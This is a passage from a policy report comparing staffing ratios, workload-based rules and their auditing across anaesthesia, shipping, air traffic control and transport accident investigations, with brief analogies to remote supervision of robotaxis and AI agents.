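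The nurse is also a good fallback, because a trained person can often keep a patient stable for a few minutes if the doctor is late.

### Medicare's conditions for directing four cases

Medicare's cap of four simultaneous cases comes with conditions on what the doctor does in each. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the doctor must examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthesia plan and personally take part in its most demanding steps, including induction, when the patient goes to sleep, and emergence, when the patient wakes. The doctor must also monitor each case at frequent intervals, according to *7 Rules for Medical Direction of Nurse Anesthetists* in Becker's ASC Review.

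Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, explain that many hospitals follow Medicare's conditions for all patients because they do not tell staff how each patient is insured, to reduce the risk of worse care for some. Trainee doctors need closer supervision than nurse anaesthetists, and accreditation rules allow an anaesthetist to supervise at most two trainees at once.

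A doctor who directs a nurse anaesthetist receives half the fee per case that they would receive for doing the case alone. Directing two cases therefore pays as much as doing one alone, and directing four pays twice as much. This gives doctors and their employers a financial reason to have each doctor direct more cases at once, up to the cap.

A doctor can stay within the cap and still be unable to meet the conditions. At the hospital Epstein and Dexter studied, the first patient of the day in each room needed about 22 minutes of the doctor's time. If four patients were ready at once, a doctor working alone would reach the fourth after 66 minutes. The patients would have to wait, or the doctor would miss steps that Medicare requires a doctor to attend.

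### Complications when doctors cover more rooms

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns, Saager and colleagues, 2022) compared 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. It excluded operations for which hospitals usually fix the staffing ratio, such as heart surgery and caesareans, and operations at night, at weekends or on holidays.

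Anaesthetists sign in and out of each operation on an electronic record. The researchers used these times to calculate the average number of operations an anaesthetist was covering during each patient's surgery. In their example of a two-hour surgery, the anaesthetist covers two operations for the first 12 minutes, three for the next 60 and four for the last 48, an average of 3.3.

The study then matched patients who were similar in age, health, hospital and type of operation but whose doctors had different workloads. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of complication: heart, lung, digestive, urinary, bleeding or infection.

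| Average operations per doctor | Patients | Deaths or complications | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,555 | 4.88% | 5.48% |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 5.06% (baseline) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.23% | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.74% | 5.75% |

Burns and colleagues found that patients whose doctor covered between three and four operations at once had a 14% higher rate of death or complications than those whose doctor covered between one and two. The rise was 0.69 percentage points, or about one more patient in every 145. For doctors covering between two and three operations, it was about one more patient in every 530.

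The figures, including the 14% increase, combine deaths with complications, and only about 9% of the patients counted had died. The researchers could not grade the complications by severity from the hospital records, so those counted probably range from minor infections to heart attacks.

All these doctors were within Medicare's cap. Risk rose steadily from the second group to the fourth, so the data do not show that four is the point where supervision becomes unsafe. Averages above four were too rare to study. Doctors may avoid a fifth case because of the lower fee, or they may think five rooms are too many.

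### Why the busiest doctors' patients might differ

Hospitals do not assign rooms to doctors at random. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that doctors should cover four rooms only when they think it is safe. If hospitals follow that advice, the busiest doctors' patients are healthier than average in ways that matching may not capture, and the true effect of a heavy workload is larger than 14%.

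The opposite error is also possible. An anaesthetist may be supervising four rooms because the hospital is short of staff or unusually busy that day. The surgeons and ward nurses would then be stretched too, and their workload would cause some of the extra complications. Burns and colleagues had no measure of how busy the surgeons were.

Patients whose doctor covered only their own operation give some idea of how large such errors could be. They had the lowest rate before adjustment, but after adjustment their rate was 0.42 points higher than the baseline group's. More attention from a doctor is unlikely to cause complications. According to Burns and colleagues, hospitals may assign one doctor to one room both for high-risk patients and when there is little other work. If the high-risk patients explain the difference, the adjustment missed an effect more than half as large as the 0.69 points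 linked to heavy workloads. The study gives good reason to suspect that covering four rooms harms some patients, but it is weaker evidence than a study of a change in the law, such as Queensland's nurse ratios.

Other research is inconclusive. Burns and colleagues cite an earlier single-hospital study in which incidents that caused no lasting harm became more common as anaesthetists' workloads rose. That study covered only ratios from 1.6 to 2.2 cases per doctor and did not adjust for differences between patients. Kheterpal acknowledges that other researchers need to replicate the newer result.

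In *Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality*, Dexter, Hindman and colleagues (2024) used eight years of daily ratings of anaesthetists' supervision at one hospital. They found that differences in patients and operations had little effect on the annual quality of supervision. This does not contradict Burns and colleagues, because the study measured ratings, not complications. Supervision could also be poor for half an hour every morning without noticeably changing the yearly average.

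### Too many patients at half past seven

Epstein and Dexter looked for that kind of short-lived problem in a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital, covering 15,656 operations. For each minute of the day, they counted how many patients needed an anaesthetist present. They included induction, emergence, steps such as turning an unconscious patient over, and emergencies such as prolonged low blood pressure.

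The study compared this count with the number of doctors the hospital would have at different ratios. With all 24 rooms open, there would be 12 doctors at one for every two rooms and eight at one for every three. The study recorded a supervision lapse when patients who needed a doctor outnumbered the doctors for at least five minutes.

At least one lapse would have occurred on 35% of days if each doctor had supervised two rooms, and on 99% of days if each had supervised three.

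These figures assume that any free doctor can help in any room, so they exclude times when both of a doctor's rooms needed help at the same time but a colleague could step in. Lapses would be more common if each doctor could work only in their own rooms.

The cause was that the hospital scheduled the first operation in most rooms for about the same time, and every first patient needed an induction. The number of patients who needed a doctor peaked by 8 am on at least 96% of days, and at 7:30 on average. If 24 patients were ready together and each induction took 22 minutes, eight doctors would need three rounds to reach them all, and the last eight patients would wait 44 minutes.

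An earlier simulation by Paoletti and Marty, based on data from French hospitals, had predicted this morning peak. Epstein and Dexter report that when each anaesthetist supervised two rooms, the simulated risk of a lapse ranged from 14% to 87%. The risk was highest in hospitals with short operations and few operating rooms, where pooling helps least. Adding one doctor with no assigned rooms greatly reduced it.

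### How serious a lapse would be

Epstein and Dexter calculated the lapses that would have happened at a given supervision ratio, and did not observe any patient going without a doctor. They counted a whole day as having a lapse if it had even one five-minute shortage.

Abouleish and Stead replied that a hospital sometimes delays a case until an anaesthetist is free, and that anaesthetists cover for one another. Epstein and Dexter had already allowed for cover between colleagues, so that point does not weaken their result. The point about delay matters more, because a patient who is still awake can usually wait safely for an induction. Many lapses in supervision would therefore delay surgery without putting anyone in danger.

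Some of the researchers' colleagues also thought that an experienced nurse could manage a simple induction without a doctor in the room, as long as a doctor was immediately available. If they are right, the count includes many moments when a doctor did not need to be in the room.

On the other hand, Epstein and Dexter set a high threshold for emergencies. They did not count every drop in blood pressure or oxygen that would lead a nurse to call a doctor, and they ignored shortages lasting less than five minutes. Their results are better evidence of when there are too few supervisors than of how many patients are harmed.

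### Removing the morning peak

A hospital could reduce the peak by staggering its first operations, so that each doctor's patients are ready at different times. It could also bring in extra doctors for the first hour. To estimate the benefit, Epstein and Dexter removed all work up to 8 am that needed a doctor and counted the remaining lapses.

| Ratio of doctors to rooms | Days with a lapse | Without the morning peak | Without the peak, but counting staff breaks |
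|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| 1:3 | 99% | 14% | 62% |

Without the peak, one doctor supervising three rooms would have had fewer lapses than one supervising two rooms did with the peak. Breaks undo much of this gain. Each nurse needs about half an hour of cover at lunch, and with three rooms per doctor the hospital would need extra staff to provide it. Their wages would offset some of the savings from employing fewer doctors.

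The 14% is probably too optimistic for staggered starts. Epstein and Dexter deleted the early inductions from the data, but a hospital that staggered its operations would move some of those inductions to after 8 am, when they could clash with other work. The estimate applies better to adding extra doctors in the morning, because they would take over the early inductions. That option suits a teaching hospital, where the extra doctors can do research or management afterwards.

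Staggering works in operating rooms because most of the critical work is planned, and a hospital can move a planned step such as an induction by half an hour. Only about 15% of the minutes that needed a doctor came from emergencies such as low oxygen, which a hospital cannot schedule.

It also delays some surgeons, and hospital managers closely monitor late first operations. Epstein and Dexter suggest starting late in the rooms that are likely to finish early, which would avoid overtime costs.

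### Average load and simultaneous demands

This hospital would have had too few doctors at some point on almost every day, even though the critical work at the start and end of operations would have taken up only about a third of their time on average. The 24 rooms handled about 62 operations a day. If each needed 22 minutes of a doctor's time at the start and three at the end, the total would be about 26 hours, while eight doctors working ten hours each have 80 hours between them. The doctors would also have examinations and routine checks to do.

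A simpler example separates the effect of the ratio from the effect of the timetable. Suppose each room needs its doctor for one ten-minute period every hour, and no colleague can help. The last three columns show the share of time when at least two rooms need the doctor at once.

| Rooms | Share of the doctor's time needed | Periods evenly spaced | Periods at random | Periods all at the same time |
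|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 7% | 17% |
| 4 | 67% | 0% | 13% | 17% |

A doctor supervising four rooms has no conflicts if their timing is well spaced, but bad timing can cause conflicts for ten minutes in every hour with only two rooms. If the timing is random, going from two rooms to four doubles the load and makes conflicts nearly five times as common. Real operations overrun, so no timetable could keep conflicts at zero, and an emergency could still occur during another patient's induction.

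Burns and colleagues' measure gives the same score to a doctor who covered three rooms with inductions an hour apart as to one who covered three inductions at once. The researchers suggest that later studies look at the ratio during critical steps.

If the extra complications come from simultaneous demands, hospitals could prevent some of them with a better timetable, without more doctors. If they arise because a doctor with four patients knows less about each one, or checks on them less often, only giving each doctor fewer patients at a time would help.

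Companies that run AI systems create some of their own peaks. A robotaxi company that sends out every car at six in the morning, or a software company that starts all its agents at midnight, could spread those starts over an hour or two. Staggered starts would not prevent surges caused by unplanned events such as power cuts, so companies would still need reserve staff or safe fallbacks. For planned work, a regulator could limit both the number of systems one supervisor oversees and the number of critical steps those systems may have in progress at once. An agent about to make a large payment would then have to wait if its supervisor was already checking another agent's payment.

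## Audits of workload-based staffing in shipping and air traffic control

A workload-based staffing rule could allow for busy hours, which a ratio of doctors to operating rooms does not. Cargo ships already have such a rule, but it works badly, mainly because the company that pays the crew also estimates their workload, and the crew have reasons to hide their true workload when the estimate is too low.

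### How a ship gets its crew size

The shipowner assesses the work on board and proposes a crew to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. If the flag state approves, it issues a minimum safe manning document, which lists how many people the ship must carry and what qualifications they need. This minimum is based on estimated workload but stays the same however busy a voyage is.

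The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, publishes principles for deciding how many crew a ship needs. It asks flag states to consider the number needed at peak workload, but the Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning* points out that no mathematical formula turns the principles into a crew size. In Britain, *Merchant Shipping Notice 1868 Amendment 1* calls for working arrangements that let the crew finish all their duties without risk of breaching the minimum hours of rest. Those minimum hours therefore serve as a practical test of whether a crew is large enough.

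Those limits are loose. Seafarers must get at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, which allows a 91-hour working week. An international labour convention let countries choose between this limit and a maximum of 72 working hours a week, according to the *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio* (2014) by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. The rest-based limit therefore allows 19 more hours of work a week. Under a later exception, a seafarer may work 98 hours a week for up to two weeks.

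### Two officers on the bridge

On many small cargo ships in European waters, only the master and the chief officer are qualified to take charge of the bridge, and they alternate six hours on and six hours off. At sea, the bridge needs an officer for all 168 hours of the week, and two officers may legally work a combined 182 hours.

| Officers sharing the watch | Hours on watch, each per week | Legal hours left for other work, each per week |
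|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 7 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 |

With two officers, each has an average of one hour a day for paperwork, route planning, safety drills and everything else. A third officer raises that to five hours. A two-officer crew is legal only if there is almost no other work, but on short routes there is a lot. The Danio, a cargo ship with two officers, made ten port calls in six weeks, and its chief officer supervised the cargo work in port.

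Seafarers may split their daily rest into no more than two periods, one of which must last at least six hours. An officer interviewed for *A culture of adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020) described having to reach the bridge 15 minutes early to take over the watch. On a six-hour rota, that leaves five and three-quarter hours of rest, which violates the rule even without any extra work. Some companies have switched to watches of seven and five hours, which satisfies the rule by giving each officer one longer rest period a day but doesn't reduce their working hours. One interviewee refused to adopt this schedule, calling it a way to cover up the real problem.

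MAIB's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) examined accidents from 1994 to 2003. The United Kingdom's *Review of the Principles for Establishing the Safe Manning Levels of Ships*, a paper for the IMO, summarises the study's results from 65 collisions, groundings and near misses. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and two-thirds of the ships in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Danio* reports that the study also found two watchkeepers were not enough to operate a seagoing ship safely, especially when port calls kept disrupting their rest. By 2014 MAIB had recorded nine more groundings of ships with only two watchkeepers.

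These figures do not show how much safer a third officer would make a ship. To calculate that, investigators would need to know how many ships sailed with two officers and how many with three, including on voyages without accidents. If most small ships had two officers, most groundings of small ships would involve ships with two officers even if a third made no difference.

Project Horizon, a European study of fatigue in seafarers, provides a fairer comparison because it included both six hours on, six off and four on, eight off, the usual rota with three officers. Watchkeepers were sleepier on the six-hour rota. *Quantifying an inconvenient truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of those on that rota slept on the bridge at some point.

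A fixed minimum of three watchkeepers would prevent the most obvious underestimate, an owner's claim that two are enough, but it would not cover work that its drafters had left out. An owner could also give the third officer new duties or carry one fewer deckhand, as some Californian hospitals seem to have cut assistants when they had to add nurses. A third officer would not improve the lookout if the company still left each officer alone on the bridge at night.

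### Flag states that compete for ships

An owner who dislikes one flag state's decision can register the ship elsewhere. Flag states earn revenue from the ships they register, so each has a reason to accept a small crew.

Baumler and colleagues, at the World Maritime University in Sweden, interviewed 81 people, including 20 ships' officers, 21 port inspectors and representatives of shipowners. One inspector who had worked for several flag states said that these states are supposed to verify the crew an owner proposes but "in most cases" simply agree to it. Another interviewee used to approve crews for a European government. When this official refused a proposal, the company, the union and the official's own administration all objected, and the official ended up approving a crew that seemed too small, with a condition such as no sailing at night.

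These accounts cannot show how often flag states approve crews they doubt are adequate, because the researchers chose the interviewees and did not check the approvals against ships' actual workloads. But flag states clearly have an incentive to approve such crews, and even the shipowners' representatives agreed that crew sizes did not match workloads.

After the 2004 study, the United Kingdom asked other countries to require at least three watchkeepers, but too few agreed. MAIB recommended another attempt after the Danio ran aground. That recommendation was only partially accepted, and according to MAIB's *Annual Report 2014*, the first proposal had met considerable opposition. An interviewee from a non-governmental organisation described three or four failed attempts in about ten years to end the six-hour rota. This person said some flag states forbid the rota on their own ships but will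 not fight other countries over it.

Britain's rules for ships trading near the coast were no stricter than those of the Danio's flag state, Antigua and Barbuda. Britain would have required another officer only if the ship traded without geographical limits, so its rule followed distance more closely than workload. A longer voyage may justify a larger crew for other reasons, but a ship on short routes calls at more ports and so may have more work for each officer.

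A fixed minimum would end competition over crew size only if every flag state had to apply it. If one country adopted it alone, owners could move their ships to another register. The same competition weakens the workload-based rule and has so far blocked a worldwide minimum.

Robotaxi companies are less mobile, because a car in San Francisco must obey the rules that apply there. They can still choose which city to enter first, and a city that wants the investment might accept a small remote staff. A national minimum would prevent that, as long as it also covered remote centres abroad.

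### Records that fit the limits

If an owner underestimates a ship's workload, the crew's records should show officers repeatedly exceeding the limits on working hours. The flag state can treat this as evidence that the ship needs more people. This check fails when the crew alter the records.

On the Danio, the crew entered their hours in a spreadsheet after the work was done. A cell turned red if the hours entered were too long, and the crew changed them until the warning disappeared. On 14 March 2013, two days before the ship ran aground, the chief officer worked 17 hours, but the record shows 14, the legal maximum. Port inspectors had already found false records on the ship in 2009.

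Bhatia and colleagues ran an online survey in six languages in 2022 to find out how common this is, and analysed 6,304 responses from seafarers of 113 nationalities. Respondents reported working an average of 74.9 hours a week. More than a quarter (28.1%) said they averaged less than ten hours of rest a day, so breaches were routine for them.

| Statement | Seafarers who agreed |
|---|---|
| I exceed the limits at least once a month | 88.3% |
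| I sometimes alter the record when I exceed them | 64.3% |
| I report breaches to the company | 50.3% |
| When we report a breach, the company questions how the ship is run | 66.7% |
| It expects us to alter the record | 60.1% |
| It tells us to alter the record | 49.1% |
| It does not respond | 46.7% |
| It sends extra crew | 22.4% |

The main reasons for altering records were to avoid trouble with inspectors (80.2%) and with the company (75.0%). Three-quarters of respondents said their ship needed more people, and those who gave a number asked for about three on average.

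Tired seafarers may have been keener to answer the survey than rested ones. The figures are also rough. Most respondents had no days off, so their average working day of 11.5 hours implies a week of about 80 hours, not 75. The ITF Seafarers' Trust, a charity set up by the international transport unions' federation, paid for both the university's studies, although the researchers say it did not influence the second. Coston writes in *Further damning findings on seafarer fatigue* that the first study was controversial with the industry.

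On the other hand, shipowners' associations helped to promote the survey, and some people hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous questionnaire. Earlier surveys gave similar results. Only 37% of British seafarers in one study, and 31% of junior Latvian officers in another, said they never under-recorded their hours. The newer survey does not show what share of all records is false, because someone who alters one entry a year could truthfully say they sometimes do it. But it is strong evidence that a flag state cannot judge a crew's workload from rest records alone.

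Marine Link (2026) reports that the university's newer survey of 4,372 seafarers again found long hours and little rest. An officers' union commissioned the survey.

### What inspectors can check

The recording software often makes matters worse. Of the seafarers who used it, 93.6% said it warned them when they exceeded a limit. A captain could respond to the warning by giving someone a rest, but the crew can also use it to find which entry to change. Some programs let crews cite an "emergency" to excuse long hours. An accident investigator told Baumler and colleagues that crews could do this for almost any repair, such as work on a seawater pump that the ship needs in order to sail.

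Port inspectors routinely look at the watch schedule and rest records, but those interviewed said they rarely checked whether the records were true. They have little time on each ship and need clear grounds before they can inspect more closely. Baumler and colleagues suggest that the two-officer rota itself should count as clear grounds.

Inspectors could also compare ships' rest records with their overtime sheets. One captain described ships that keep two accounts, an official record of rest and an overtime sheet that has to be accurate because the crew's pay depends on it.

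Better records of working hours would not be enough by themselves. Helen Sampson, who directs a research centre on seafarers, says in Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* that fatigue persists despite better monitoring of hours. When Bhatia and colleagues asked seafarers to rank long-term remedies, the seafarers placed crew sizes that reflect the real work above tamper-proof monitoring.

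Auditing a fixed minimum depends less on records, because an inspector can count the people on board and check their certificates. Counting is less useful for checking rules about what people do after the inspector leaves. International rules required the ship Danio to post a lookout at night, and its records named two crew members for the job, but neither had done it. Investigators found that the crew of another ship, the Priscilla, had falsified records to convince auditors that an extra lookout had been on duty at night.

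Ships must also have an alarm that detects when the officer on the bridge stops responding, and crews sometimes switch it off. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) covers 81 investigations since the alarm became compulsory. In 20 of them, an officer was alone on the bridge in darkness or poor visibility, the alarm was off, or both. A robotaxi company could similarly evade a fixed staffing ratio by listing someone as on duty while that person answered passengers' calls.

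Individual remote supervisors would find it harder to falsify their hours and answers, because software can log each request and reply as it happens. The company would still control the log, but a regulator could compare it with records kept for other purposes, such as payroll, passengers' complaints or the city's reports of blocked streets.

### Staffing targets for air traffic controllers

The FAA employs most US air traffic controllers, so it sets its own staffing targets instead of approving a company's proposal. Planners estimate how many controllers must be at work to handle the expected flights, then add people to cover breaks, training, leave and days off.

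Two staffing models can use the same traffic forecast and produce different totals because they use different figures for how long a controller can direct traffic each shift. Suppose a facility needs ten controllers directing traffic for 16 hours every day, or 58,400 hours a year, and each controller works 215 shifts a year after leave and training. If a controller can direct traffic for five hours of each shift, the facility needs 55 people. If breaks and other duties reduce that to four hours, it needs 68, almost a quarter more. An agency short of money would have a reason to assume five hours, and an outsider who saw only the traffic figures would not notice the assumption.

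A national total can also hide local shortages. If two facilities each need 50 controllers, and one has 60 while the other has 40, their combined total is still on target. The ten extra controllers cannot fill the gap until they learn the other facility's airspace. A robotaxi company whose officers each know only one city would have the same problem. A fixed minimum would reveal the shortage only if it applied to each facility on each shift.

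Even then, overtime can hide the shortage. If the 40 controllers each worked 50 hours a week, they would fill as many shifts as 50 people working 40 hours. An inspector would find enough controllers on duty to meet a fixed minimum even though they were tired, as could happen at American reactors during the pandemic. Any minimum number of people on duty therefore needs a limit on their hours, and the ships show that the regulator must be able to verify those hours.

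A hiring target also does not settle what to do when too few controllers come to work. Managers can slow traffic by holding aircraft on the ground, but this delays passengers immediately, while the added risk of carrying on as normal may never become visible. A rule could remove some of the pressure to carry on by setting in advance how much traffic a facility may accept with a given number of controllers. This would be a ratio, but one based on the work at that facility, and managers who could not find more staff could comply by accepting fewer flights.

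Ships have no similar option between sailing with an exhausted crew and being formally detained, which counts against the ship. Baumler and colleagues propose letting port inspectors delay a ship until its crew has rested, without recording a detention. The delay would still cost the owner money, so an owner whose ships were often delayed might find it cheaper to hire the third officer.

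## Accident investigations where staffing was in question

Accident investigators can often establish what each person was doing in the last seconds, what they could have seen and whether another colleague might have helped. They cannot tell how often the same staffing is safe, because they study only operations that ended in an accident. The count of ships that ran aground with two watchkeepers has the same limit.

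Suppose 30 airports have one controller in the tower at night and another 30 have two. Each group works about 11,000 night shifts a year. If both groups averaged one fatal accident a year, each would have a 37% chance of getting through a given year without one. A year with one fatal accident in the first group and none in the second would therefore be weak evidence that one controller is too few.

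### The second operator in Uber's test cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had previously put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel and introduced a tablet that made the note-taking simpler. The company told investigators that the change let it run more test cars.

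The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for nearly a third of the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
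| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but holds off braking for a second, partly so that the operator can take over |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
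| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. The extra work did not matter in this crash, because the operator was not using the tablet. The lost safeguard may well have mattered, because a colleague would almost certainly have noticed a television show that played for the whole trip, even though someone looking at a laptop could easily have missed the pedestrian in the two seconds when braking would still have helped. The NTSB describes the second operator partly as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

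A camera could have done some of the second operator's work. Uber's cars already had one facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It included the loss of the second operator in its findings but did not list it as a separate contributing factor.

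Uber's fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. That record was poor evidence that the operators' supervision worked, because an inattentive operator gets the same results as an attentive one until the software fails. Operators may have become less attentive as the software improved. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail.

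Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars, more than six per car, so headcount would not have revealed a problem either.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two operators in each car. It also installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds, kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking on, and drove no faster than 25 miles an hour. Because Uber made these changes together, nobody could tell from a better safety record afterwards how much the second operator had contributed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer driving software would have braked in time without human help.

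### Controllers with more than one job

Three air accidents raised similar questions about controllers. In each of them, the number of people at work was only one of several problems.

| | Überlingen, 2002 | Lexington, 2006 | Washington, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Two aircraft collided, killing 71 people | An airliner tried to take off from the wrong runway, killing 49 | An airliner and an army helicopter collided, killing 67 |
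| Staffing | One controller worked while a colleague rested | One controller worked where official guidance called for two | The tower combined two control positions |
| Controller's condition | Overworked | Two hours' sleep in the previous 24 | High workload |
| Communication | The controller's order conflicted with an automatic command | The pilots' unrelated conversation distracted them | A blocked radio transmission cut out part of a message |
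| Procedures | International rules on automatic commands were ambiguous | Pilots did not need a specific clearance to cross each runway | A helicopter route ran too close to a landing path |

The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling the aircraft that collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to the German investigators' findings, as listed by Aviation Safety Network, Skyguide had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. A rule requiring two controllers on the shift would not have prevented this if it counted the resting controller. California's rule for psychiatric hospitals avoids this problem by counting only nurses who are awake and on duty.

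A limit on aircraft per controller might not have helped either. The two aircraft that collided were the only ones in that sector of the upper airspace, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*. Yet RFE/RL (2004) reported that investigators described the controller as overworked and found that controllers had noticed the danger too late. The investigators also faulted Skyguide for leaving open workstations unattended at night, so the traffic in one sector was probably a poor measure of the controller's workload.

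A second controller at the desk might have seen the danger sooner in the Überlingen collision. But according to SKYbrary, one crew obeyed the controller's late order instead of the command from its own collision-avoidance system. The international rules on how pilots should respond to such commands were ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and more controllers would not have made them clearer.

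Traffic was busy in Washington on the night of 29 January 2025, and one air traffic control position handled both helicopters and the aircraft using the runways, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The NTSB named the combined position's workload as one of the causes of the accident, along with the helicopter route and a heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

This finding concerns how the tower divided its work, which a minimum number of controllers in the building would not determine. The tower needed a way to decide when traffic was too heavy to combine the positions. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that the tower's procedures gave supervisors no tool for judging such risks as they arose. A load-based rule could help, for example by setting the number of aircraft at which the tower must separate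 the positions. Even with such a rule, the helicopter route would have been too close to the landing path. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident to failures in airspace design and risk management at both the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Army.

### Two pilots on the wrong runway

Before dawn on 27 August 2006, the crew of Comair flight 5191 was told to take off from runway 22 at Lexington, Kentucky. They lined up on runway 26 instead, and it was too short (NTSB, 2007). Both pilots were qualified, but neither caught the error in time. Only the first officer survived.

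The NTSB (2007) found that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use the available cues and to cross-check that they were on the right runway. Each pilot was supposed to catch the other's mistakes, but their conversation about other matters had made both lose track of where they were. Each may have taken the other's silence about the runway as confirmation that it was the right one.

The controller had a separate view from the tower and so could have been a more independent check, but was busy with an administrative task. Only one controller was on duty, contrary to an FAA order, according to Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007). The NTSB voted narrowly that the controller's actions were not a cause, and it could not determine whether the staffing decision had contributed. But the president of the controllers' union said he seriously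 believed that a second controller would have prevented the crash, Insurance Journal (2008) reported.

The NTSB's caution seems right. After the crash, the FAA added a second controller to Lexington's night shift, with one responsible for radar and the other for the tower, according to AviationPros' *Federal Study Finds Staff Shortages in Control Towers*. If the work had been divided this way that morning, the radar controller would not necessarily have been looking at the runway. The tower controller would have had less to do, but might still have turned to the administrative task. AIN's *Pilot Error Blamed in Comair Crash* reports that the NTSB recommended that controllers not do such tasks while aircraft are moving. That recommendation addresses the distraction directly and may not require extra staff.

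The controller was also tired, having taken a two-hour nap between a shift that ended at 2:30 pm and one that began at 11:30 pm, according to AVweb's *NTSB Links Controller Fatigue To Comair Crash At LEX*. A second controller on the same schedule might have been no more alert.

The FAA's guidance hardly worked as a minimum staffing requirement. After the crash, two members of Congress asked the transportation department's Office of Inspector General to find out whether the FAA had issued it in writing or only verbally. The inspector general's best estimate was that 33 of 62 towers had failed to meet it during the period studied. Duluth and Fargo also had only one controller scheduled on the night of the crash, and neither had a similar accident.

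Claims Journal's *Study* (2007) reports that Lexington had arranged for a radar centre in Indianapolis to take over some of its overnight radar work from March to November, but never put the plan into effect. The plan might have met the guidelines without adding anyone to the tower. The lone controller would have had less radar work that August morning, but would still have been the only person there to notice a plane on the wrong runway.

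### One engineer at Lac-Mégantic

Late on 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and left it for the night. Its 72 tank cars carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes supplied by a faulty locomotive. The locomotive caught fire after the engineer left, and firefighters switched it off. The air then leaked away, as Occupational Health & Safety (2014) explains. The train rolled about seven miles into Lac-Mégantic, derailed at 65 miles an hour and killed 47 people.

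*Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors. The board could not conclude whether running the train with one person had contributed to the poor braking. A second person could have set more brakes or asked whether the engineer's seven were enough. But the engineer regularly parked trains on that slope, and a colleague trained by the same railway might have accepted the usual number. The railway left the train unattended overnight, so nobody would have been on board when it began to roll, whatever the crew size.

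The board was firmer about regulation. Elizabeth May's *Backgrounder* reproduces its finding that, without rules for one-person trains or a requirement for the government to approve and monitor railways' plans, such trains may run without all the necessary defences. This supports making railways prove that one person is enough, but it does not show that one person is too few.

### The American rule on train crews

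The disaster led the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to start reviewing crew sizes the following month. The agency proposed a minimum of two people in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and issued a new rule in 2024. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit describes the rule's terms and the evidence for it in its judgment in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a case that railways brought to overturn the rule.

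Most trains must have two crew members, but a railway can obtain an exception. The largest railways must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be at least as safe as two, and the FRA then invites public comment. Smaller railways can keep their established one-person services if they notify the FRA and take certain precautions. These include a device that sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer shows no activity.

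The FRA had little accident data to support requiring two crew members. In 2016 it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe, and in 2024 it still lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits. It relied instead on research into how engineers and conductors share mental work, the growing length of freight trains, some of which reached nearly three miles, and doubts about a new automatic train-control system. It also cited about 13,500 public comments, more than 98.5% of which supported the rule.

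The FRA's main statistic was a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022. Judge Branch, who dissented, objected that the FRA had not connected these accidents to crew size. The objection is strong, because most trains already had crews of at least two throughout that period. The figures could equally be evidence that a second crew member prevents few such accidents.

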